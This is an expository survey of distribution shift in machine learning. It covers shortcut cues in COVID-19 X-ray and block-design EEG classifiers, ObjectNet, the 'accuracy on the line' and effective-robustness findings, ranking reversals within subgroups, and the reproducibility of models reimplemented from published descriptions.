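In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks to detect COVID-19 in X-rays. Their positives were 408 X-rays that other researchers had gathered from journal figures and websites, and their negatives came from the NIH. The networks did well on held-out X-rays from these collections but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did much worse on the first dataset, even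 though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

The gap could have arisen because journals tend to print clear cases, while the Spanish positives were people with a positive laboratory test, whose lungs might look normal. To test this, DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained. Simpler models had the same gap, so the size of the network didn't explain it either.

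They then looked for the cues in three ways:

- Saliency maps estimate how much each pixel contributed to the output. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left-right markers, arrows drawn on journal figures, and the edges of the image.
- A generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains image-making networks against others that try to spot their fakes, learned to redraw negative X-rays to look positive and the reverse. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but it often changed the markers and the brightness of the borders too.
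- Swaps tested a suspected cue directly. The researchers exchanged the left-right markers of a positive and a negative X-ray and left everything else alone.

In the pair of X-rays they describe, the swap multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million and divided those for the positive image by about 280. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only four raised the odds for the negative image by more, and none lowered the odds for the positive image by as much. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top of the picture, where they tended to appear in positive ones, also raised the odds for that X-ray about 700-fold.

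### How much of a drop a cue explains

The swap is strong evidence that the network used the markers, but it doesn't show how much of the lost performance was due to them. To measure that, the researchers would have to remove the markers from all the training images, retrain the network and see how much of the gap closed. Even then, the retrained network might rely more on some other cue, such as the position of the shoulders.

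Zech and colleagues trained one network on data from two hospitals. Its AUC fell from 0.931 on the combined test set to 0.815 in Indiana. The Indiana AUC was no lower than the network's AUC within either original hospital, so by this rough comparison the hospital cue could account for the entire fall.

But networks trained at only one hospital also did worse at the other. AUC fell from 0.750 to 0.695 for the one trained at the NIH, and from 0.802 to 0.717 for the one trained at Mount Sinai. Neither could have learned which hospital had more pneumonia, because each was trained on data from only one. They may have learned cues within a hospital, such as the type of scanner. The patients also differed, and the Mount Sinai labels counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. The study couldn't separate these causes.

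A shortcut can also work at the new hospital, and then the external score is too high as well. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, about as well at new hospitals as at the original ones. If either is related to COVID-19 in both places, a network can use it to predict the disease in both. They concluded from this and the loss of half the performance that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of the disease. That seems plausible, but they didn't measure the share.

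### Brain recordings made in blocks

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. In 2017, Spampinato and colleagues reported a network that could tell from about half a second of EEG which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at. It was right 82.9% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. The best earlier result they cited was 29%, on at most 12 kinds of object.

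Six people each looked at 50 pictures of every kind of object. All 50 pictures of one kind appeared in a row, for half a second each, and the next kind began after a 10-second pause. The researchers cut the recording into one segment per picture and divided the segments between training and test sets, so every test segment came from the same 25-second block as many training segments. EEG voltages drift slowly, partly because of changes in the skin, so segments recorded close together look alike. A network could learn each block's drift and use it to name the object without using any brain response to the picture.

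Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, noticed that the original type of network was still right 92.9% of the time when it got a single millisecond of signal, chosen at random. A brain's response to a picture unfolds over time, so one millisecond should not have been enough. They made new recordings of one volunteer, with the pictures in blocks and in shuffled order. An expanded version, *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, had six volunteers. Some of the same researchers then repeated the tests with more networks, as Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues report in *Confounds in the Data*. Their results for the original type of network, without filtering out the slow drift, were:

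| Recording and test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original recordings, original division into training and test | 94.7% |
| Original recordings, tested on a person left out of training | 2.7% |
| New recordings in blocks | 64–92% |
| New recordings in shuffled order | 1–2% |
| Shuffled order, with the block's number as the label instead of the object | 70–95% |
| Trained on one run in blocks, tested on another with the same order | 3–38% |
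| Trained on one run in blocks, tested on another with a different order | 3–4% |

The fifth row is the strongest evidence, because the network predicts labels that have nothing to do with the pictures as well as it predicts the object when the pictures come in blocks. The second row is weaker evidence, because brains and electrode positions differ between people, so even a real brain response might not carry over from one person to another.

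The last two rows point to another cue, the time since the start of the run. The network sometimes did better than chance on a separate run if the kinds of object came in the same order, which suggests that the signal also changes in a similar way from the start of each run. Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues (2020), in *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*, compare this to a clock in the signal. If each kind of object has its own time slot, a network can identify the object from how long the run has lasted.

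### The dispute over how much the timing mattered

The original group replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, 2020). They conceded that slow drift had inflated the 83% accuracy, because they had used unfiltered signals by mistake. When they kept only fast activity, between 55 and 95 cycles per second, the original network's accuracy was 21.8% and a newer network's was 48.8%. They argued that these results reflected real decoding, since activity this fast should carry little trace of slow drift.

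They supported this with two tests. In the first, they gave the trained networks EEG from the pauses between blocks, when the screen was blank. If the networks were relying on when the EEG was recorded, they should have predicted the kind of object shown just before or just after the pause. The networks did so 4 to 9% of the time, and chance was 5%. This counts against a strong timing cue, though networks trained on EEG from people looking at pictures may handle EEG from a blank screen differently.

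In the second test, Palazzo and colleagues made their own shuffled recordings and used each block's number as the label. Accuracy was at most 11.4%, so they estimated the inflation at less than 10 points. The critics had run the same kind of test, also with filtered signals, and measured 53.3%, about 50 points above chance. Their accuracy for real objects shown in blocks was almost identical, at 53.4%.

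Palazzo and colleagues blame the critics' procedure for the difference. The critics recorded for more than 23 minutes without a reported break, whereas the original sessions lasted about four minutes. Palazzo and colleagues think the bored volunteers stopped responding to the pictures, which left little but drift in the signal. The critics also trained a separate network for each person, while the original group pooled data from all six people, which should make one person's drift less useful to the network.

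Their own results don't fully support the figure of less than 10 points. When they used the critics' type of network on one person's data at a time, with a wider range of frequencies, it predicted the block's number correctly 19.6% of the time. Guessing among the 20 blocks would be right 5% of the time, so the inflation was about 15 points. With pooled data, the inflation was still about 11 points. Ahmed and colleagues add that filtering can't remove the problem, because the mix of fast and slow activity changes slowly during a recording.

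Both groups found that accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the pictures and used the correct labels, but they disagree about why. The critics argue that shuffling removes the timing cue and that there was no other useful cue. The original group says shuffling also weakens the brain's response, because people react more consistently to a run of similar pictures.

*Object classification from randomized EEG trials* reports an experiment that helps settle this. One man looked at 40,000 shuffled pictures over ten sessions. Each picture was shown for two seconds, followed by a one-second pause, and the researchers checked in all 100 runs that his brain was responding to the pictures. The best network was right 5.1% of the time, about twice the chance rate. The runs still lasted 20 minutes each, and he was only one person, but the result suggests that EEG contains some information about the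 object, though far less than the early papers implied. *NeuroStream*, which criticises both designs, also got close to chance with shuffled pictures. It proposes showing each kind of object in several small blocks.

In *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) put electrode caps on ten watermelons and recorded for over an hour from each. They cut the recordings into 40 blocks, as in the original experiment, and labeled each block with a kind of object. A simple network predicted these labels with 88.8% accuracy. Its accuracy was 69.8% on recordings of people who had been listening to speech and had seen none of the pictures. Timing alone is therefore enough to produce the high scores, although the experiment doesn't show how much it contributed to any particular human result.

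On balance the critics have the better case, because nobody in these studies has come close to 49% with a design that separates the object from the time. The original group hasn't accepted this, and *Rebuttal to 'Comments on 'Decoding Brain Representations by Multimodal Learning'* (Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, 2024) called a later evaluation by the critics ineffective and unfair. But more recent work such as *Brain-to-Image Generation* (2026) treats the inflation as established and tests on kinds of object absent from training.

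Similar cues turn up in other EEG data. In *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a network that guessed which letter people were writing tended to confuse neighbours in the alphabet, such as f and g, more often than letters with similar shapes, which would make sense if the letters had been recorded in alphabetical order. Checking which classes a model confuses is easy and needs no new data.

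Shuffling doesn't remove every shortcut. If people see the same pictures in the training and test recordings, a network can learn to recognise individual pictures instead of kinds of object. *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind, 2025) identified 16 publications with this problem and estimated that it had inflated their accuracies by 4.46 to 7.42%. The inflation grew by 0.26% for each 1% of reported accuracy, so about a quarter of an apparent improvement between models was probably not real.

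### Photographs with unusual backgrounds and angles

Models can use the background and viewpoint in ordinary photographs as shortcuts for recognizing objects, since a chair, for example, usually stands upright in a room. Barbu and colleagues built ObjectNet in 2019 to make these cues less reliable. They paid people to photograph household objects with a phone app, varying the background, the object's position and the viewpoint. The dataset has 50,000 images of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. Networks that did well on ImageNet were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet's images of those 113 kinds.

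Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that many of ObjectNet's photographs show several objects, while the networks had learned from pictures that often show only one. If the label is "teapot", a network that names the table under it is marked wrong. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in 18,574 images and ran six networks on only the contents of the boxes. Accuracy was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than on the whole images. For bananas, it rose from 27% to 70%.

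Borji's networks did worse on whole images than those in the original study, so comparing his results for cropped images with the original figures suggests that cropping recovers less, 10 to 15 points of the drop. Even if cropping recovered 30 points, a gap of at least 15 would remain. Some of that gap may come from problems with the dataset, since Borji found wrong labels and objects that people could hardly recognise.

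Cropping also makes the object larger, so the gain doesn't come only from removing the background. Because ObjectNet changes background, position and viewpoint together, the overall drop doesn't show how much each contributes. Borji's test used networks from 2012 to 2019, and the size of the gap applies to models of that period.

*Objaverse* (2022) tested how viewing angle alone affects performance. It rendered 3D models of objects from 12 random angles each, against the same plain background, and showed the images to versions of CLIP, a type of network trained on a very large number of captioned web images. Performance fell sharply when the objects appeared from unusual angles.

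### When more varied training data help

Adding data from the same source doesn't remove a shortcut, because the cue predicts the label just as well in the new examples. Data from a second source can create a new one. When Zech and colleagues added NIH X-rays to those from Mount Sinai, the network could use the difference in disease rates between the hospitals, which it could not do when trained on either one alone. Its AUC in Indiana was still higher, at 0.815, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for the networks trained at one hospital. The extra data may have helped there, though 39 cases of pneumonia are too few to be sure. But the AUC on the combined test set rose to 0.931, which made the improvement look much larger.

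Their five artificial datasets all had the same number of patients from the same two hospitals, but the gap in performance between those hospitals and Indiana nearly vanished only when both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia. A team that combines data from several hospitals should therefore check that the disease is about equally common in each, or take a sample in which it is. This isn't possible if every positive case comes from one source, as in the early COVID-19 datasets. DeGrave and colleagues point out that methods that make a network's features look the same for every source also fail in that case, because removing all information about the source would also remove the information about the label.

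Whether variety removes a shortcut can also depend on the network. Palazzo and colleagues added a strong timing pattern to their EEG recordings. The critics' type of network reached 66.8% accuracy on the block recordings with one person's data at a time, but only 8.7% with six people's data pooled, because the pattern did not mean the same thing for everyone. Another network fell from 67.4% to 30.3%. But networks that combined all the electrodes from their first layer onwards did about as well or better with pooled data, so six people did not provide enough variety to remove the shortcut for them.

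CLIP's trouble with photographs taken from unusual angles suggests that even a huge training set may lack important variety. People usually photograph things from the front, so collecting more of their pictures adds few views from below or behind.

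## Comparisons of many models across many changes of data

An experiment on one cue can explain why one network fails on one new dataset. To look for a general pattern, researchers have scored hundreds of models on both an old and a new test set. The two accuracies are often so closely related that the models' ranking on the old set holds on the new one, even though the old scores overstate how accurate each model will be. This pattern has important exceptions, several of them in medicine. An average over all the new cases can also hide groups where the ranking is reversed.

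### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models for *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). They trained many models on data from one source, scored each on a test set from that source and on another from elsewhere, and plotted one accuracy against the other. Each dot is a model, and a model that does equally well on both test sets lies on the diagonal. The dots usually lay close to a line below the diagonal. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues would also have allowed a wide cloud, because it only limits how far the dots can be from the diagonal.

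Both axes show z values on the probit scale, as in the earlier comparison of CIFAR-10 scores, because a straight line fits the dots much better on that scale than in percentages. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in new accuracy that the line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.

| Training data | New test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
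| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| FMoW, satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| YCB-Objects, computer-drawn objects | The same objects with altered lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
| iWildCam, photographs from automatic wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, networks first trained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
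| iWildCam | Cameras in new places, networks trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

The fit on ImageNetV2 was as close as on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 sets. Only the last row shows a loose fit. On CIFAR-10, even old methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image by finding similar training images, fell on the same line as modern networks. Changing the training settings, stopping early or using as little as 1% of the training images moved a model along the line but not off it.

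The clearest exception was Camelyon17, a collection of breast tissue images in which the model must spot tumours. Its new images come from a hospital that stains and scans tissue differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from the original hospitals, accuracy on the new images ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 also did not fit the pattern, especially random noise added to every pixel, for which R² was only 0.44.

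### Why the dots might form a line

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which a line appears. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the input x be a list of d numbers equal to yμ plus bell-curve noise of standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier multiplies the inputs by weights θ and answers with the sign of the sum, θ·x. Its accuracy is Φ(z), where

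z = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)

and ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. In the new data, the average moves from μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the noise changes from σ to γσ. Substituting these gives

z′ = (α/γ) z + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖).

The last fraction is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the random direction. In many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, and the cosine is typically around 1/√d, or 0.003 for 100,000 inputs. The second term is therefore close to zero, and every classifier's new z is about α/γ times its old one. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, an accuracy of 95% falls to 87.5%, and an accuracy of 80% falls to 72%.

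The argument fails if the shift is related to the weights. This happens when an adversary designs the shift to fool particular models, and it can happen when extra training data contain information about the shift. The argument also fails if the original inputs vary more in some directions than in others and the new noise doesn't. To test this, Miller and colleagues replaced the uniform noise on CIFAR-10 with noise that varied in the same directions as the images. R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93, which is good support for this part of the theory.

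The model doesn't explain the size of the drop on real images. It covers two classes, and its line predicts no drop at 50% accuracy, whereas z fell by a roughly constant amount for networks on CIFAR-10.1. Mania and Sra proposed an explanation that doesn't depend on bell curves. They expect a line if each example is about as likely to occur in the old data as in the new, and if weaker models rarely classify an example correctly when stronger ones get it wrong.

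Miller and colleagues also tested networks trained on ImageNet, with no training on CIFAR-10, on the original and rebuilt CIFAR-10 test sets. These networks lost less accuracy on the new images than networks trained on CIFAR-10 did, but they still lost some. Training on the original data therefore probably explains part of the usual drop, and harder new images probably explain the rest. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) similarly found that new test sets contained more images that networks tend to confuse, and that this was a major source of the drop.

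### The right ranking with the wrong accuracy

Where the linear trend holds, someone choosing between two models can pick the one with the higher benchmark accuracy, but can't count on getting that same accuracy on new data. A hospital that needs 90% accuracy may find that even the best model on the benchmark falls short on its own patients.

Once several models have been tested on labelled new data, one can fit the line and use it to predict another model's accuracy on that data. Some methods estimate the line without labels, from how often models agree with each other. Either way, the prediction applies to that change of data or a similar one. Miller and colleagues conjecture that, for changes such as CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, the new accuracy of models trained only on the original data stays within one point of the line. Even so, two models whose predicted accuracies differ by less than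 two points could rank in the opposite order on the new data. A high R² across models that range from poor to excellent is weak evidence of how the top two will rank.

The line also helps to interpret a drop in accuracy on a retest. If a model loses 10 points and the line predicts that loss for any model with the same original accuracy, its developers don't need to look for a fault in that model. If the line predicts a loss of only 3 points, they should check for leakage or an error in the retest.

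### Effective robustness

A technique that raises accuracy on new data may do so only because it makes the model better in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore defined effective robustness as a model's height above the line:

effective robustness = new accuracy − the new accuracy that the line predicts from the old accuracy.

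In their example, one model falls from 80% to 75% and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on both test sets, but it loses 14 points while the first loses 5. If the line predicted 68% for the first and 80% for the second, the models' effective robustness would be +7 and −4 points.

A model can gain effective robustness by getting worse. Suppose a two-class model scores 95% on the old data and 87.5% on the new, as in the example with α = 0.7, and we replace half of its answers with coin tosses. It now scores 72.5% on the old data and 68.8% on the new. The line predicts only 66.2% on the new data for a model with 72.5% on the old, so the model has gained about 2.5 points of effective robustness. Taori and colleagues guard against this by also measuring relative robustness, the change in new accuracy that a technique causes, and a useful technique has to raise both measures.

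"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that few techniques made models more robust to natural changes in data. It measured effective robustness, which is accuracy on the changed data beyond what a model's accuracy on the original test set predicts. Networks trained to resist tiny adversarial changes to pixels gained an average of 6.7 points of effective robustness on one set of video frames, but the technique lowered their accuracy on those frames by 8.5 points. Robustness to artificial blur, noise or weather was a poor predictor of robustness to changes in real photographs. Only larger and more varied training data helped on several natural changes, and not always. A network trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points. Of two networks trained with the same 300 million images from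 Google, one gained 1.1 points and the other lost 0.2.

CLIP was the first large improvement. On ImageNetV2 it lost about 6 points, compared with 12 for most ImageNet models. CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways at once, so Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, varied them separately. They recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images. They then trained one network on the images with this text and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. The two had about the same effective robustness, so learning from language wasn't the cause. They also turned the captions of a more varied collection into class labels by searching for class names, and found that training without a language model could match CLIP's training method on that collection. Earlier experiments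 had shown that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness, so the number of images wasn't the cause either, which left the variety of the images as the remaining explanation.

The comparison on identical images used weak models, and the networks trained on text reached at most 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question. But the comparison's result agrees with what Taori and colleagues found for other networks.

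Further training on ImageNet tends to erode CLIP's advantage. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) describes a partial remedy by Wortsman and colleagues, who averaged the network's weights from before and after the extra training. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) reports that adding a penalty for complexity during the extra training raised accuracy on ImageNet and on all five changed test sets. The penalty also improved the trade-off between accuracy on ImageNet and on the changed sets when researchers averaged the weights.

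### When more accurate models do worse

A line can also slope downwards. If a shortcut gives right answers on the old data and wrong answers on the new, models that rely on it more will score higher on the old data and lower on the new.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong training labels can contribute to such a reversal. They trained more than 400 networks on satellite images of 30 kinds of site, arranged so that the region partly predicted the label. Without wrong labels, networks that were more accurate on the old data were also more accurate on the new data. With label noise at a rate of 0.5, this relation reversed among networks that had fitted every training label, and stayed positive but weaker among the others. To fit a wrong label, a network has to use irrelevant details of that image, which may change in the new data.

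They also proved a result for linear classifiers. Suppose the change of data leaves the useful features alone and affects only nuisance features, which have nothing to do with the label. Let the classifier use k nuisance features, with weights between τ and M in size. The change pushes these features by independent random amounts with spread σ, and on average the push goes against the weights by at least γ. Let C be the highest score the classifier gives to any positive case. If C is at most kτγ, the chance that the change turns a correct positive answer into a wrong one is at least

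1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²).

With τ, M and σ all 1, γ = 0.5 and C = 20, this chance is at least 22% for 50 nuisance features and 99% for 100. The total push grows in proportion to k, while its random variation grows only with the square root of k. In simulations with noisy labels, a larger training set raised accuracy on the old data and lowered it on the new data, because the classifier used more nuisance features to fit the larger number of wrong labels.

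The theorem gives conditions under which accuracy collapses but does not show how often they occur. A noise rate of 0.5 is far higher than the rate in a carefully labelled dataset. Still, the experiments give reason for caution about data that a program has labelled automatically.

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found reversals without adding noise. They retrained the last layer of each of ten networks for Camelyon17 for one to ten epochs. Among versions of the same network, those with higher accuracy on the original hospitals tended to have lower accuracy at the new hospital. The pattern disappeared when they plotted all ten networks together and kept only the versions trained for ten epochs. They argue that earlier studies missed such reversals because those studies compared different architectures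 after full training and discarded models that weren't the best on the old data.

Four of five further datasets also showed reversals. In one, models sorted scientific abstracts from a different period into 172 subjects. Another was an artificial set of bird photographs whose backgrounds switched between training and testing. The ordinary versions in the Camelyon17 experiment had similar accuracy on the old data, so those results are better evidence against using the benchmark to decide when to stop training than against using it to separate good models from bad ones.

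### Subgroups where the ranking reverses

Even a clear upward line describes only the average over the new cases. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for groups of cases where models with higher old accuracy did worse. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset and recorded which new cases each model got right. Their program, OODSelect, gave each new case a weight between 0 and 1, then adjusted the weights in small steps to minimize the correlation between old accuracy and accuracy on the weighted cases, while keeping the total weight near a chosen number of cases.

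A search like this could find a meaningless pattern in the models it used, so the researchers used some models to choose the cases and others to measure the correlation. The table gives the largest groups they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| Task | New cases | Largest group with a reversed relation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays with or without a finding | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
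| Toxic comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumours in Camelyon17, one new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Tumours in Camelyon17, another new hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Objects in photographs (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Animals on wildlife cameras (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects in sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the new cases and −0.60 in the group of 55,000. Both can be true because the better models have a large advantage on the remaining cases. A model that is 2 points worse than another on 77% of patients and 20 points better on the rest is about 3 points better overall.

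Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, saying that the best average model could be the worst for 6 to 75% of the new data. (The paper gives the X-ray share as 75% in one place and 77% in another.) This claim goes further than a negative correlation, which shows that better models tended to do worse in the group, but not that the best model came last or lost many points.

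The groups are unlikely to have arisen by chance, because random groups of the same size still showed a positive correlation. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal either, because the correlation was near zero on the cases that most models got wrong. The conclusion held when the researchers chose the cases with one family of architectures and tested with another, although the strength of the correlation changed.

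Shortcuts may not be the cause in every dataset. Wrong or inconsistent labels can have the same effect, because a better model is more likely to give a correct answer that the label marks as an error. This is a real possibility for the chest X-rays, which come from collections with different labelling methods. The wildlife pictures are better evidence of shortcuts. The selected group included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, whereas the remaining pictures looked more like the training data, with bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight.

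A hospital may also find it hard to tell which patients belong to such a group. One category of lung-lining conditions made up 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of all the new ones, too small a difference to identify the group. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in an earlier version that the positive correlation is often a product of averaging, but in the conference abstract they wrote more cautiously that it "can be" one.

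### Do the popular test collections favour the line?

Many of these datasets belong to two collections. DomainBed has seven image datasets, each with images from several sources, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. WILDS covers changes that occur in practice and includes Camelyon17, iWildCam and FMoW. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) cites a DomainBed finding that ordinary training, done carefully, can match or beat many methods designed to handle new sources.

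Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, think the choice of datasets explains this result. The benefit of removing shortcuts from a model can be seen only if the shortcuts stop working in the new data. If they keep working, ordinary models that use them do well on both test sets, and the dots form a rising line. The researchers derived conditions for a dataset to reveal reliance on shortcuts, proved that a strong rising line can't occur under those conditions, and found such a line in most of the leading datasets. They recommend looking for natural events that upset old patterns, such as a pandemic.

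Their argument is convincing for tests of methods that remove shortcuts, but it doesn't show that the line is an illusion. If shortcuts usually still work on photographs from a new place, we should expect a rising line for those photographs. Nobody has a random sample of the changes in data that occur when models are used, so we can't use the share of datasets with a line to estimate how often a ranking will hold.

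A model that does well on one new dataset may do badly on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other datasets at many points during training. For each dataset, they calculated how far the model's accuracy was above or below the level predicted from its accuracy on the original task. Doing better than predicted on one dataset sometimes went with doing better on another and sometimes with doing worse, with no consistent pattern across models. The largest OPT model, trained on one dataset, scored 86.0% on a second and 49.7% on a third, where guessing gives 50%. The study covers only one task and models of up to about 30 billion weights, but it is a good reason not to call a model robust after one successful retest.

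A benchmark ranking is most likely to hold when the new data contain the same classes and the same useful cues, as in rebuilt test sets and most new collections of everyday photographs. It is least likely to hold when the link between a data source and the label changes. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) changed how common each label was in each data source and found no strong relation between old and new accuracy on the worst-served group across five training runs. In a more extreme case, Zech and colleagues trained five pneumonia networks on different mixes of patients from two hospitals. The networks' ranking by AUC on new X-rays from those hospitals was exactly reversed on X-rays from Indiana.

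## Attempts to reimplement models from their published descriptions

Researchers need a model to compare its scores on old and new data, but often they have only the paper and must reimplement the method from its description. When Recht and colleagues did this for Fisher vectors, an older image-recognition method, their version fell 17% short of the published top-5 accuracy, even before they changed the data. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the model's five best guesses. The models in their study had a smaller average loss, 8.2 points of top-5 accuracy, when moved to ImageNetV2.

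The weaker reimplementation was good enough to test whether an older method followed the same trend as neural networks. Its ordinary accuracy fell from 35.1% to 24.1% on the new images, about as much as the networks' accuracy. But anyone who compared the published figure with the reimplementation's score on the new images would have attributed the whole difference to the images, including the part caused by the reimplementation.

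Let f be the published model and g the reimplementation. Write S(f) for the accuracy of f on the original test set and S′(g) for the accuracy of g on the new one. Then

S(f) − S′(g) = [S(f) − S(g)] + [S(g) − S′(g)].

When a reimplemented model scores lower on new data than the published accuracy, part of the drop can come from the reimplementation and part from the change of test data. Testing the reimplemented model on the original test set as well separates the two. Recht and colleagues divided the second part into overfitting, a change in the data collection process, and sampling error.

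### Details that papers leave out

Papers explain a network's main idea and often omit smaller choices. Any of these can change the result:

- Layer order: most image networks alternate filters with steps that rescale the filters' outputs and steps that set negative values to zero. Swapping the last two gives later layers different inputs, and in a very deep network the order can decide whether training works at all.
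- Normalisation: batch normalisation rescales a layer's outputs by the average and spread of the current batch. After training, the program should switch to stored averages. If it doesn't, the output for one patient depends on who else is in the batch.
- Padding: programs add a border of zeros so that filters can cover the edges of an image. Software libraries differ in where they put an uneven border, which can shift the image slightly relative to the trained filters.
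- Initialisation: if the random starting weights are too small, signals fade as they pass through the layers. If they are too large, the signals grow out of control. Either can stop the network from learning.
- Image resizing: shrinking or cropping an image changes how large the objects look, and a network does best on objects of about the size it saw in training.
- Learning-rate schedule: developers usually lower the learning rate as training goes on. If it falls too early, the weights stop short of a good solution, and if it stays high, they keep jumping around one.
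- Augmentation: with too little, a network may memorise its training images. With too much, a short training run may not be long enough to learn them.
- Stopping rule: some teams report the weights from the last epoch and others the best-scoring weights from any epoch. The second rule gives a higher score, part of which is luck if they chose on the test set.
- Seed: another random start gives a somewhat different network.

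Two implementations of a standard network can have the same name but different designs. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) points out that the "ResNet-50" in PyTorch, a widely used software library, isn't quite the network in the original paper. The original shrinks the image by applying a one-position filter at every other position in each row and column, so it ignores three-quarters of the positions. PyTorch uses a wider filter for this step, which covers all of them. The original scored 75.3% on ImageNet and the PyTorch version 76.1%, with the same number of epochs, batch size and starting learning rate. The change in where the shrinking happens may account for some of that difference.

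### One researcher and 255 papers

Raff tried to reimplement methods from 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without looking at the authors' code (*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, 2019). He succeeded with 162 of them, or 63.5%.

Raff usually counted a reimplementation as a success if it confirmed at least three-quarters of the paper's claims. As a last resort, he accepted results within 10% of the published numbers. A reimplementation that scored 82% where the paper reported 90% could therefore count as a success, although the same gap on a new dataset would look like a serious failure.

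Raff recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which were associated with successful reimplementation. The p-value in the table is the probability of seeing an association at least this strong if no association existed.

| Feature of the paper | Link with success | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Raff needed few readings to write the program | Positive | 10⁻²⁴ |
| The authors replied to questions | Positive | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
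| The paper specified the training settings | Positive | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| More equations per page | Negative | 0.004 |
| More tables per page | Positive | 0.010 |
| The authors released code | Not significant | 0.21 |
| Year of publication | Not significant | 0.96 |

With 26 tests, about one p-value would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance, but the three strongest results are far too strong to be explained that way. Part of the link with readability comes from how Raff measured it. He used the number of readings, and people reread a paper when its method won't work.

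Raff's finding about code suggests only that authors who release code describe their methods about as well as those who don't. He never used the authors' code, so he didn't test whether having it helps.

Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers. Raff reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only one of the other 24. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, suggest that authors who knew their results would hold up may have been more willing to answer. These 50 papers were also harder to reproduce than the rest, as Raff succeeded with 46% of them and 68% of the other 205. Still, if the replies did help, they probably supplied something the papers lacked.

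Raff kept no record of why attempts failed, but remembered unclear notation, missing steps, formulas left for the reader to derive, and settings that seemed minor but made a big difference. Raff rarely suspected that a result was false. One attempt succeeded only after four and a half years of on-and-off work, so some of the 93 failed attempts might have succeeded with more time.

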